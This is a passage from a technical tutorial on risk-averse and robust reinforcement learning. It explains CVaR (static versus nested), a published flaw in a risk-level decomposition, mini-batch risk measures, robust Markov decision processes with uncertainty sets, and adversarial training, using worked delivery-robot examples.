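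| Curve applied to rewards | 7 | −23.10 |
| Curve applied to temporal differences | 6 | −500.14 |

This large difference favours transforming surprises, but it doesn't directly support the κ rule. The winning curve has four parameters, which control the steepness and the bend separately for good and bad surprises. The κ rule is the special case with no bend, and Shen and colleagues report no score for it. For most participants, the fitted curve flattened in both directions, so a surprise twice as large had less than twice the effect. This flattening matches prospect theory, the standard psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, but the κ rule can't reproduce it.

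The game also makes it hard to tell caution from a failure to learn. A person who never discovered that high investments lead to better states would invest little and appear averse to risk. Choices can look cautious for other reasons too. Delétang and colleagues found that even their risk-neutral agent slightly avoided the risky payment, which they attributed to noisy exploration during training.

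Brain scans from the investment game gave some further support. The values from the fitted model correlated with activity in several regions, including the striatum and the insula, while the values from ordinary Q-learning predicted no activity even at a lenient threshold. The model's surprises also correlated with activity in the ventral striatum. However, the surprises were strongly correlated with the rewards, so the analysis left the rewards out and can't show which of the two the striatum was responding to.

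Shen and colleagues conclude that people's sensitivity to risk can come from how they weight surprises, without a separate risk signal in the brain. Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025), in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, report evidence that such a signal exists. Their 41 participants saw cues that predicted outcomes and rated both, which let the researchers estimate how risky each person expected an outcome to be and how wrong that expectation was. Activity in the anterior insula followed these errors about risk. The two findings are compatible, since the brain could both track risk and weight surprises unequally, but they undermine the idea that one mechanism is enough.

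A fixed κ may also be too rigid to describe people, because surprises then change the estimates but not the attitude to risk. A theory of learning in the basal ganglia, a group of brain regions, predicts that a positive surprise makes a person more willing to take a risk and a negative one makes them less willing. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in a choice task and report behavioural evidence for it in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*.

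Unequal learning rates don't always indicate an attitude to risk, either. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to a reversal-learning task, in which the best option changes from time to time. People choose among three options, and each choice pays either 0 or 1. If an option pays 1 with probability p, the rule values it at

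p(1 − κ) / [p(1 − κ) + (1 − p)(1 + κ)]

This always rises with p, so once the estimates have settled, the options rank in the same order for every κ between −1 and 1. A person with a high η₋ in this task may just be quicker to abandon an option that has stopped giving rewards, and may not be averse to risk.

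## Optimising the average of the worst outcomes

Neither β nor κ tells an operator which outcomes the agent is guarding against. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure in banking regulation, does. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so an agent with α = 0.1 plans for the worst tenth. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For a return R,

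CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − E[(z − R)⁺] / α }

where (z − R)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of z, or zero if it doesn't. The best z is the cutoff, the return at the edge of the worst fraction α.

In the delivery example with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of ledge trips consists of the 5% that end in a fall and another 5% that end safely. Their average is (−20 + 10)/2 = −5. The same calculation for other values of α gives

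- ledge: 10 − 1.5/α, or −20 if α is below 0.05
- detour: 6 − 0.007/α, or −1 if α is below 0.001
- stay: 0

| α | Ledge | Detour | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.50 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 5.97 | 0 | detour |
| 0.05 | −20 | 5.86 | 0 | detour |
| 0.01 | −20 | 5.30 | 0 | detour |
| 0.001 | −20 | −1 | 0 | stay |

The robot switches from the ledge to the detour when α falls below about 0.37 and stays at the depot when α falls below about 0.0012. Like the κ rule, CVaR equals an ordinary average under distorted probabilities. The agent multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes by 1/α until they add up to 1, and ignores the rest. At the first switch, this raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.134, almost the same increase at which the robot left the ledge under the κ rule.

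A drawback of CVaR is that it ignores outcomes outside the worst fraction α. At α = 0.05, the ledge is worth −20 whether a safe crossing earns 10 points or 10,000. Su and colleagues describe the entropic value-at-risk as a close approximation of CVaR. At this level it also gives the ledge −20, but it is much more conservative about the detour, with a value of 2.26 instead of 5.86.

### Measuring risk once or at every step

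In a task with several steps, the planner can apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole run (static CVaR), or at every step, to the value of what follows (nested CVaR, which Du and colleagues call iterated CVaR).

Suppose a task has two steps, and each independently loses one point with probability 0.1. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs consists of the 1% that lose two points and another 9% that lose one, so the static measure is a loss of (0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = 1.1 points. The nested measure averages the worst tenth of results at each step. Those results all lose one point, so the total loss is 2 points. Over ten steps the static loss is about 2.85 points and the nested loss is 10, although only one run in ten billion loses a point at every step.

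This build-up of caution can reverse a decision. For 100 deliveries without discounting at α = 0.1, static CVaR is about 727 points for always taking the ledge and 593 for always taking the detour. Nested CVaR is also 593 for the detour, but −500 for the ledge. A total that low would take 50 falls in 100 trips, which has a probability below 10⁻³⁶. Unlike static CVaR, nested CVaR doesn't account for good and bad luck cancelling out over many trips.

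Du and colleagues recommend the static form where a bad result only means a larger loss, as in finance, and the nested form where the agent must avoid catastrophic states at every stage, as in clinical treatment. This seems sensible, but α loses its plain meaning in the nested form. An operator who sets α to 0.1 for a task with many steps may get a policy close to the minimax one.

### Why static CVaR needs a memory

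Nested CVaR has a simple Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = CVaR_α over s′ of [ r(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ]

The equation works because raising the value of a next state never lowers the CVaR. The agent can therefore choose the best action in each state without knowing how it got there. Value iteration converges as it does for the average return.

Static CVaR lacks this property. At α = 0.35, the robot would take the detour if it had only one delivery to make. If it has two, the best plan is to take the ledge first, then the detour if it crosses safely or the ledge again if it falls. This plan has a CVaR of 12.05, compared with 11.96 for two detours. The best second action depends on the result of the first trip, even though the robot is at the same depot with the same routes.

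The reason is the cutoff z, which is 16 points for this plan. After a safe crossing, the robot needs six more points to reach it. The detour nearly always earns those six, and any points beyond them don't count. After a fall, the robot needs 36 more points, which no route can earn. The run is then certain to be among the worst 35%, so every further point counts in full and the robot should maximise its average score.

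A planner can find such policies by adding the amount still needed to the state:

1. Choose a target z for the return and store it as the budget.
2. After each step, subtract the reward from the budget and divide the result by γ.
3. Find the policy with the smallest average shortfall at the end, which is an ordinary decision problem once the budget is part of the state.
4. Repeat this for other targets, and keep the one with the highest z minus the average shortfall divided by α.

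If the operator recalculates after a fall, treating the remaining trip as a new task with α = 0.35, the robot will abandon its original plan and take the detour. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, call a measure time-consistent if it rules out this kind of conflict. When two plans start with the same result and one is at least as good from then on, that plan must be at least as good overall. They cite a theorem that any time-consistent measure with a few basic properties must have the nested form. A different formula therefore can't avoid both the build-up of caution and the changes of plan, except in cases such as the ordinary average, for which the nested and static forms are the same.

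### A shortcut that turned out to be wrong

The budget is continuous and may have no natural limits, so many researchers considered the method inefficient. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed storing a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. This level is the fraction of runs continuing from the current state that belong to the worst α of all runs. In the example with two deliveries, it starts at 0.35. After a fall it rises to 1, because every run with a fall is among the worst α, and after a safe crossing it drops to about 0.32. A robot that plans its last trip at these levels makes the right choice in both cases.

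Finding the levels while also choosing the policy is difficult. Chow's method works backwards. For every way of dividing the tail among the next states, it finds the best action in each, then takes the division with the lowest total. Many later papers adopted this method, and some claimed that it would find the optimal policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

Hau, Delage and colleagues refuted this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) with a problem that has only one decision. A fair coin puts the agent in state A or state B. In B it gets 10 points. In A it can accept 0 points or take a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. The risk level α is 0.5.

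If the agent accepts 0 points in A, the worst half of all runs consists of those through A, and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10 in state B, so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0.

The shortcut gives 4. It takes 60% of the tail from A, where both actions are then worth 0, and 40% from B, which contributes 0.4 × 10. A larger share for A would make the gamble attractive, and the method assumes that the agent would then switch to it. But a real agent has to choose one action in A before knowing which runs will turn out worst. The shortcut's value is too high because it lets the action depend on the division. The shortcut can also lead to a bad policy, since a planner may break the tie in A in favour of the gamble and end up with −14.

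A finer grid doesn't remove the error, which comes from the order of the two optimisations. Hau and colleagues note that the error affects several published algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The risk levels give the right answer when the policy is fixed in advance, which may be why the error went unnoticed for eight years. It doesn't affect methods that store the return so far.

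Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found that repairing the algorithm would not be enough. Risk levels were appealing partly because one policy could serve every operator, each starting it at a different α. Godbout and Durand constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting levels, whatever algorithm produces it. They advise training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

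*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) gives value iteration and Q-learning methods for static CVaR that solve for all budgets on a grid at once, so one run covers every α. In a test, a robot had to cross rough terrain without wasting fuel. Q-learning converged after 50,000 iterations, and its results closely matched those of value iteration except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the Q-learning results varied more. With both methods, the bad tail of the returns shrank as α decreased.

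Another option is to use a different risk measure, the entropic value-at-risk. Su and colleagues point out that it always has a stationary optimal policy in undiscounted tasks that are sure to end, so the agent needs no budget.

### Learning from the worst runs

An agent without a model can estimate CVaR from complete runs. The simplest policy gradient method for static CVaR works as follows:

1. Run the current policy many times and sort the runs by return.
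2. Keep the worst fraction α and discard the rest.
3. Change the policy's parameters to make the actions in the remaining runs less likely, in proportion to how far each return lies below the cutoff.

A small α wastes most of the data. With α = 0.01, only 10 of 1,000 runs affect the policy, so the agent needs about 100 times as many runs as a risk-neutral one to get the same amount of usable data. Even then, it may miss rare bad outcomes, as it may with exponential utility. If no late parcel turns up in 1,000 detours, the robot estimates the CVaR at 6 instead of 5.30.

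Learning can also stop. Suppose α is 0.04 and the robot takes the ledge on 90% of trips and the detour on the rest. Falls make up 4.5% of all trips, so the worst 4% are all falls with a return of −20. The cutoff is also −20, so no retained run lies below it and the policy doesn't change. The robot can learn that the detour is better only if it takes the ledge on fewer than 80% of trips.

*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every run but cuts high returns down to a cap. The cap is z in the formula for CVaR. Once z is fixed, maximising the rest of the formula means maximising the average of the return or z, whichever is lower. With a cap of 6, a ledge trip averages 4.7 points and a detour 5.993, so the robot can learn from any starting policy to prefer the detour. A cap of −20 would give all trips the same capped return. The paper reports a significant improvement in a number of environments over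 methods that discard runs, but finds that some environments are sensitive to the minimum value of the cap.

### Learning the distribution of returns

An agent can train a critic, which predicts what will follow each action, instead of collecting complete runs. In 2019, *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* used a critic that predicted the mean and variance of the return, and calculated CVaR as if the return were normally distributed. The normal approximation works badly when disasters are rare and large. For the ledge at α = 0.05, it gives a CVaR of about −5 instead of the correct −20.

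Later critics learn the whole distribution of returns. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes one that uses a fixed grid of possible returns and stores the probability of each for every state and number of remaining steps. The critic starts with the last step and works backwards, combining the rewards with the distributions for the next states. It then calculates the CVaR of the starting state from the stored probabilities. In a task of H steps, a grid with a spacing of Δ adds an error of at most HΔ, so with ten steps and a spacing of 0.1, the result could be off by as much as 1.

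The paper also shows why an agent should not spread its samples according to how often it visits each state. In its example, the agent visits two states equally often, and their rewards have the same mean and variance, but only one can lead to a return below the cutoff, so only errors in that state affect the CVaR.

Even with a perfect critic, the robot needs a memory. After a fall in the example with two deliveries, a robot that knows the exact return distribution for each route and picks the one with the best CVaR at α = 0.35 will take the detour, whereas the optimal static policy takes the ledge. To act correctly, the robot has to combine the distribution of future returns with the points it has already won or lost.

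### Markov risk measures

Andrzej Ruszczyński developed a general theory of nested measures, known as Markov risk measures. The agent replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation with a risk measure such as CVaR. Ruszczyński and Zhang use costs, so their measures are based on the highest costs instead of the lowest returns used here.

Most such measures are hard to learn because they depend nonlinearly on the probabilities, so a single observed next state gives a biased estimate. CVaR is an exception because, for a fixed cutoff z, the expression inside its formula is an ordinary average, which single samples estimate without bias. The agent can therefore treat z as part of its action and learn the value of each action-cutoff pair.

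For other cases, Ruszczyński and Zhang propose mini-batch measures. A simulator draws N next states for the same state and action, and the agent updates its estimate towards the worst of them. With N = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. With N = 2 the ledge is worth 7.08 points and the detour 5.99, so the robot still takes the ledge. It switches to the detour at N = 3 and stays at the depot once N reaches 1,945.

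Patel and Ruszczyński (2026), in *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning*, show that the average of the worst of N draws equals a particular mixture of CVaRs at different levels. Using batches of two therefore gives a mild but legitimate measure of risk, and it avoids discarding data because every batch contributes to learning. The method requires a simulator because it needs several outcomes of the same step from the same position, and a robot on a real ledge can't repeat a step that way.

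### Regret bounds for nested CVaR

Du and colleagues give an algorithm for nested CVaR in the same setting as Worst Path learning, with episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far and works backwards with the nested equation. It adds a bonus to the value of each action, proportional to H/(α√n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Rarely tried actions therefore look attractive, more so when α is small. After K episodes, the total regret is at most of order

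min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } × HS√(KHA) / α

up to a logarithmic factor. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and w the smallest non-zero probability, under any policy, of being in a given state at a given step.

The power of α comes from the same build-up as before. Focusing on the worst next states can multiply the probability of reaching a state by up to 1/α at every step, so a state that the agent rarely visits can dominate the value. With α = 0.1 and ten steps, 1/√(α^(H−1)) is about 31,600. If w is 0.001, the other term, 1/√w, is only about 32, and the smaller term sets the bound. Multiplying by the final 1/α makes the bound about 316 times its value for the ordinary average. Since regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, the same guarantee takes about 100,000 times as many episodes. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the factor with w also appears in the lower bound.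 As α approaches 0, the bound becomes useless, and the separate analysis of Worst Path learning applies instead.

Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a similar bound for mini-batch measures when the agent represents values by d features instead of a table, of order d^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K, again up to logarithmic factors. Even with N = 2, N^(H−1) is 512 for a ten-step task. Another measure is the average minus κ times the average shortfall below it (a different κ from Neuneier and Mihatsch's). For its batch version, the factor per step is at most 1 + κ, however large the batch.

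### Average and tail results in recent experiments

*BCPPO* (2026) illustrates why an experiment should report both the average and the tail. It compares seven methods on five control tasks with a limit on the average cost. Of the 175 final policies, 18 (about 10%) met the limit on average but had a CVaR above it, which checking only the average would have missed.

Improving the worst outcomes can make the average outcome much worse. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an agent that repeatedly decides whether to retain or replace something. Its figures are long-run costs per step rather than returns of whole runs, so lower is better.

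| Policy with the | Average cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|
| lowest average | 6.01 | 15.47 |
| lowest CVaR | 8.13 | 15.22 |

The learning method for CVaR found the policy with the lowest CVaR in all 30 runs. But that policy reduces the tail cost by 1.6% and raises the average cost by 35%, which few operators would want. The paper also tests a criterion that combines CVaR and the average cost, and its figures correspond to CVaR plus 0.3 times the average. The policy with the lowest average cost scores best under this criterion, and it would still score better than the lowest-CVaR policy with any weight on the average above about 0.12.

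Patel and Ruszczyński report a more favourable result. Their simulated underwater robot collects data at points on a grid, delivers it to transmitters, and may be destroyed at any step. A neural network decides whether to collect or transmit next, and a standard shortest-path algorithm plans the route. They trained one policy with N = 1 and another with N = 2 on 7 × 7 grids and tested both on 300 new 10 × 10 layouts. Instead of CVaR, they report the average shortfall below the mean, counting runs above the mean as zero.

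| Chance of destruction per step | Average reward, N = 1 | Average reward, N = 2 | Shortfall, N = 1 | Shortfall, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229.3 | 220.0 | 742.4 | 719.1 |
| 0.05 | 127.2 | 129.4 | 211.1 | 186.2 |
| 0.10 | 38.0 | 51.7 | 122.3 | 111.7 |

Without destruction, the cautious policy's average reward is 4% lower and its shortfall is 3% smaller. With destruction, the cautious policy is better on both measures. Patel and Ruszczyński's explanation is that such a measure also guards against errors in the model. This is plausible for the last row, but less so for the middle one. They trained with a discount factor of 0.95, which they say is equivalent, for a risk-neutral agent, to a 5% chance of destruction per step. The risk-neutral policy should therefore have had the highest average in the middle row, and its small deficit suggests imperfect learning or chance. The shortfall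 is also a poor guide to danger in this test, since it is largest when nothing can destroy the robot. Differences among the layouts probably account for part of the shortfall.

Ruszczyński and Zhang saw a similar pattern when an agent divided capital among five options with unknown returns. With four rounds, the cautious policy sometimes had both a higher average and a smaller spread, which they attribute to their crude approximation of the values. With eight rounds, it showed the usual trade-off, with a lower average (12.96 instead of 13.01) and a smaller standard deviation (2.34 instead of 2.41).

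Caution at each step can also improve the tail of the whole return. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), agents that couldn't observe their exact state planned with the CVaR of each immediate cost. They had the best static CVaR at α = 0.1 in every environment, although they didn't optimise it directly. Their average return was slightly worse in a version of PacMan but better in a navigation task called LightDark. The paper reports no confidence intervals for the tail figures because their variance was too high.

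## Limiting how far the transition probabilities may be wrong

Exponential utility, the κ rule and CVaR protect against unlucky outcomes, but they require a known probability of a fall. The minimax criterion doesn't require that probability, but the robot stays at the depot under it.

In a robust Markov decision process, the planner defines an uncertainty set containing all the transition probabilities it considers plausible, then chooses the policy with the highest average return under the worst member of the set. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), trace the idea back to 1973. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) laid the foundations for solving such problems by dynamic programming.

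### The robust Bellman equation

If the planner can look for the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, the optimal values satisfy

Q(s,a) = min { Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ] : p ∈ 𝒫(s,a) }

Here 𝒫(s,a) contains the plausible distributions over next states after action a in state s. If it contains only the nominal distribution, the equation above reduces to the Bellman optimality equation. If it contains every distribution over the possible next states, the minimum is reached when all the probability is on the worst of those states, which gives the minimax equation.

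Value iteration needs only one change. For each state and action, the planner finds the distribution in 𝒫(s,a) that gives the lowest average value and enters that average in the table. Each pass still multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Finding the worst distribution takes some extra computation, but Grand-Clément notes that efficient methods exist for sets with a simple shape.

In the delivery example, suppose an adversary can move up to σ of probability from each action's good outcome to its bad one. The ledge is then worth 8.5 − 30σ and the detour 5.993 − 7σ, while staying at the depot is still worth 0.

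| σ | Ledge | Detour | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | 5.99 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.05 | 7.00 | 5.64 | 0 | ledge |
| 0.11 | 5.20 | 5.22 | 0 | detour |
| 0.3 | −0.50 | 3.89 | 0 | detour |
| 0.86 | −17.30 | −0.03 | 0 | stay |

The robot switches to the detour near σ = 0.11 and stays at the depot only above about 0.86. At about 0.86, the adversary raises the probability of a delay from one in a thousand to six in seven, which no sensible operator would consider plausible. The robust robot also sets off down the corridor, unless the set includes a model in which every move fails.

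### Why the worst case has to split up by state

The robust Bellman equation is valid only if the adversary can combine any plausible distribution for one state and action with any plausible distribution for another. Researchers call a set of transition probabilities that allows every such combination (s,a)-rectangular, because a rectangle contains every combination of an allowed x-coordinate and an allowed y-coordinate.

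Without some assumption of this kind, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves this with a network of one-way roads between n towns. The agent has no decisions to make and earns one point whenever it is in its home town. The adversary chooses the probability of following each road, but the probabilities of all roads into a town must add up to 1, as must those of all roads out of it. The adversary therefore cannot choose each town's probabilities independently, and the average time between visits home is at most n steps. The return can reach its lower limit of 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is known to be hard, so finding the worst-case return is at least as hard.

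With a rectangular set, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the agent's states, its actions are the plausible distributions, and its rewards are the agent's rewards negated. Value iteration therefore works for the adversary for the same reasons it works for the agent.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but allows links between the actions in a state. Suppose a landslide has blocked one of two tracks, and the robot doesn't know which. Taking the clear track earns 6 points and taking the blocked one loses 1. An s-rectangular set can include the fact that only one track is blocked, so the robot can toss a coin and earn 2.5 points on average, whichever track it is. An (s,a)-rectangular set allows both tracks to be blocked, so either choice loses 1 point in the worst case and the robot stays at the depot.

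In the (s,a)-rectangular case, the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing the transition distribution, as Wang and Atia (2026) explain in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. The agent therefore gains nothing by randomizing, and in discounted problems some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. Under s-rectangularity, the best policy may have to be random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent must choose one of its two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

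### The pessimism that rectangularity adds

Choosing the worst case separately for each part of a task can combine dangers that never occur together. Suppose the robot has to make two deliveries on the same day, each with its own ledge and detour. In an east wind, the probability of a fall is 0.15 on the first ledge and 0.05 on the second. In a west wind, the two probabilities are swapped. The wind doesn't change during the day, so two ledge trips earn 5.5 + 8.5 = 14 points on average in either wind, compared with 11.99 for two detours.

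A rectangular set assumes the worst wind for each ledge separately. The two ledge trips then appear to be worth only 11 points, so the robot takes both detours. Each wind is plausible, but no single day could produce both. Grand-Clément uses a similar structure, in which one unknown number governs two states and does the most harm when it is high in one and low in the other. The example shows that some policies that are optimal from one starting state are no longer optimal when the starting state is random.

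Rectangular planning can also undervalue learning during a run. In another example from Grand-Clément, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to one point and the other to nothing. The agent doesn't know which is which until it sees the first result. With γ = 0.9, an agent that remembers this result can guarantee an average return of about 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.37. There are two possible models here, one for each action being the rewarded one. If the set also includes every mixture of them, memory no longer helps, because the adversary can make both actions succeed half the time. Most practical sets include such mixtures, so planning with them assigns no value to finding out which model is true.

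One remedy is to limit how often the adversary can depart from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes a version called Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, which allows at most k departures in a run. The planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, much as it counted failed moves in the corridor. Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries without discounting and σ is 0.2. If the adversary can interfere with every trip, always taking the ledge is worth 250 points and always taking the detour is worth 459. If k is 10, the ledge is worth 790 and the detour 585, so the ledge becomes the better route.

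However, the agent has to know how many departures have occurred. A real robot can detect that it fell, but not whether the probability of falling on that trip was 0.05 or 0.25. Grand-Clément also raises this difficulty, noting that a departure is obvious only when it leads to a state that the nominal model rules out.

Some researchers have tried to keep the transition probabilities of different states linked by building them all from a few shared factors. This helps less than expected, because if rewards don't depend on the next state and the adversary can choose each factor separately, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return as under the larger (s,a)-rectangular set. Grand-Clément concludes that it may be easier to use a rectangular set from the start.

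### Building a set from data

The most direct way to build a set is to include every probability reasonably consistent with the observations. After one fall in 20 crossings, a common upper limit is the fall probability at which one fall or none would occur only 5% of the time, about 0.216. At that limit the ledge is worth 3.5 points, so the robot takes the detour. After three falls in 60 crossings, the upper limit is about 0.124 and the ledge is worth 6.3 points, so the robot takes the ledge. The estimated fall probability is 0.05 in both cases, and only the amount of data differs. After 50 falls in 1,000 crossings, the limit is 0.063 and robustness reduces the ledge's value by only about 0.4 points.

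If the method for building sets of this kind captures the true model at least 95% of the time, then at least 95% of the time the policy's true average return is no lower than the planner's worst-case figure. This is because whenever the true model is in the set, it can't be worse than the worst member.

The guarantee requires the set to contain all the true probabilities at once, so each limit has to be wider in a large problem. With 1,000 combinations of state and action, a simple way to get 95% overall is to let each limit fail with a probability of at most 0.00005. For a ledge with one fall in 20 crossings, this raises the upper limit on the probability of a fall from 0.216 to about 0.47. The ledge is then worth about −4 points, less than staying at the depot, although the evidence about it hasn't changed. A rectangular set also allows all the true probabilities to reach these limits together,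 which is very unlikely.

Another approach is to include every distribution within some distance of the nominal one. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) uses total variation as the distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. With two outcomes, it equals the probability moved from one to the other, so σ in the delivery example is a total-variation radius.

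Yang and colleagues' definition lets the adversary move probability to any state, including one that the nominal model rules out. If a fall loses 20 points wherever it happens, the robot could also fall on the detour or at the depot. The detour is then worth 5.993 − 26σ and staying is worth −20σ, and the robot keeps to the ledge until σ reaches about 0.63. The larger set makes the robot take more risk because it adds more danger to the safe actions than to the dangerous one. A designer who uses total variation therefore has to decide which outcomes are possible, as in minimax planning.

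A set based on relative entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from earlier sections, behaves differently with rare events. The robot switches to the detour at a radius δ of about 0.058, where the adversary can raise the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.139 and that of a late parcel from 0.001 to 0.025. With total variation, the probability of a late parcel rises to 0.11 at the corresponding switch. With relative entropy, the robot gives up the detour at δ ≈ 5.5.

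A relative-entropy set excludes any outcome with a nominal probability of zero, however large the radius. If the robot completes 20 crossings without a fall and estimates the probability of falling as zero, every distribution in the set also gives a fall zero probability. By the 5% rule, the true probability could still be as high as 0.14, which is enough to make the detour better. The designer has to add such dangers to the nominal model by hand.

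### Checking the size of the set

For relative entropy, a sensible radius is below log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. Wang and colleagues showed that robust planning becomes minimax planning at that radius. The designer can apply the same check to each action, using the probability of its worst outcome. For the ledge, the limit is log 20, or about 3.0. With a larger radius, the ledge is worth −20 however accurately the robot has measured the probability of a fall. In the corridor, where a move fails with probability 0.01, the limit is log 100, or about 4.6, and every policy ties again at that radius.

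A radius below the limit can still be far too large. At δ = 1, a third of the limit for the ledge, the adversary can raise the probability of a fall to about 0.56. The designer should therefore convert the radius into worst-case probabilities for a few familiar actions and compare them with the data. After 20 crossings, the upper limit on the probability of a fall is 0.216, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.17. After 1,000 crossings, it is 0.063, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.0016.

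The radius also affects how much data an agent needs. Wang and colleagues show that a robust agent needs the same order of samples as an ordinary one if δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min. Between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min), their lower bound contains an additional factor of

δe^δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1, this is about 270, ignoring constants and logarithms. So an agent with little data and a large radius may not reliably find the robust policy.

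A set can also be too small for robust planning to be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues study the average reward per step over an endless run and show that robustness lowers the best achievable average by at most σH₀. H₀, the bias span, is the largest difference in total reward between starting states after subtracting the long-run average from each step. If each delivery takes one step to travel and one to collect the result, H₀ is 30 points, the difference between a safe crossing and a fall. With σ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.3 points per step. If the operator can tolerate a loss of that order, the ordinary policy is already good enough by the robust standard.

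### When an aversion to risk is a doubt about the model

Several of the risk criteria in earlier sections turn out to describe robust planners. For exponential utility, the connection is

C_β(R) = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) }

where p is the nominal distribution, q is the adversary's choice and KL is the relative entropy between them. The adversary can choose any distribution but pays for moving away from p, and a larger β makes the payment smaller. The best choice for the adversary is to multiply each outcome's probability by exp(−βR) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

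For the ledge at β = 0.1, this raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.51. The average return drops to −5.42, but adding the adversary's penalty of 8.72 gives 3.30, the same certainty equivalent as before. This also explains why exponential utility has a Bellman equation when there is no discounting. The relative-entropy penalty for a whole run is the sum of the expected penalties at its steps, so the adversary can plan one step at a time.

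A relative-entropy set with a fixed radius gives a related criterion. To find the worst average over such a set, Wang and colleagues use a formula which, with 1/β in place of their variable λ, becomes

max over β > 0 of [ C_β(R) − δ/β ]

This is the entropic value-at-risk with α = exp(−δ), so a radius of log 20 (about 3.0) corresponds to α = 0.05, the level at which the ledge was worth −20 and the detour 2.26. A designer who finds the radius hard to interpret can choose α instead.

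For CVaR, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 1/α, with no penalty for changes within that limit. In nested CVaR, the adversary can change the probabilities within the same limit at every step, regardless of what happened earlier, so nested CVaR is a robust decision process with an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set.

This explains why caution builds up under nested CVaR. In the earlier example, where each of ten steps loses a point with probability 0.1, the adversary can make every loss certain, which makes the run with ten losses ten billion times as likely as under the nominal model. Under static CVaR, the adversary can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most 10, so the adversary has to choose which losses to make more likely. This shared limit links the steps, so the set of allowed transition probabilities is no longer rectangular, and the planner has to remember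 what happened earlier in the run.

The equivalences don't determine which parameter an operator should choose. More test crossings should shrink an uncertainty set, so someone who uses β to express doubt about the model should reduce it as data accumulate. Someone who uses it to express a dislike of losses should leave it unchanged, because more data are no reason to mind a fall less. Doubt would be a poor justification for β = 0.1 after even 20 crossings, because if the probability of a fall really were 0.51, a robot would have about one chance in 70,000 of falling at most once in that many crossings.

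Ordinary robust planning protects against errors in the estimated transition probabilities, but not against chance. If the probability of a fall is known to be exactly 0.05, an uncertainty set built from data contains only that figure, and the robot takes the ledge even when its owner can't accept a single fall. An owner who wants protection from both chance and estimation error needs a set wider than the data justify, or a risk measure applied to each model in the set.

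### Training against an adversary

A walking robot has too many possible positions to list in a table, and its designer rarely knows the transition probabilities. Many researchers therefore use a computer to search for damaging disturbances while the controller learns to withstand them.

An early example is minimax differential dynamic programming, which Jun Morimoto and Christopher Atkeson applied to a simulated walking robot in 2002. The method starts from a planned movement and approximates the robot's behaviour near it with simple functions. It then computes the best control and the worst disturbance together, with a penalty on large disturbances, and repeats this around the improved movement. The penalty has the same role as the adversary's penalty under exponential utility.

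In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues replaced this calculation with two learning agents, in a method called robust adversarial reinforcement learning. One agent controls a simulated robot, and the other learns to apply forces that lower the first agent's reward. They take turns learning, each against a fixed version of the other. The limit on the forces takes the place of the uncertainty set.

A trained adversary provides weaker evidence of robustness than the minimum in the robust Bellman equation. The return under its best attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a stronger attack may exist. A controller can therefore look robust just because the adversary learned poorly.

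If the robot and the adversary take turns learning, their strategies may also never converge. On the two tracks with the landslide, the robot learns to take the left track, so the adversary learns to block it. The robot moves to the right track, the adversary follows, and the robot moves back to the left. Neither agent settles on the coin toss that would protect the robot.

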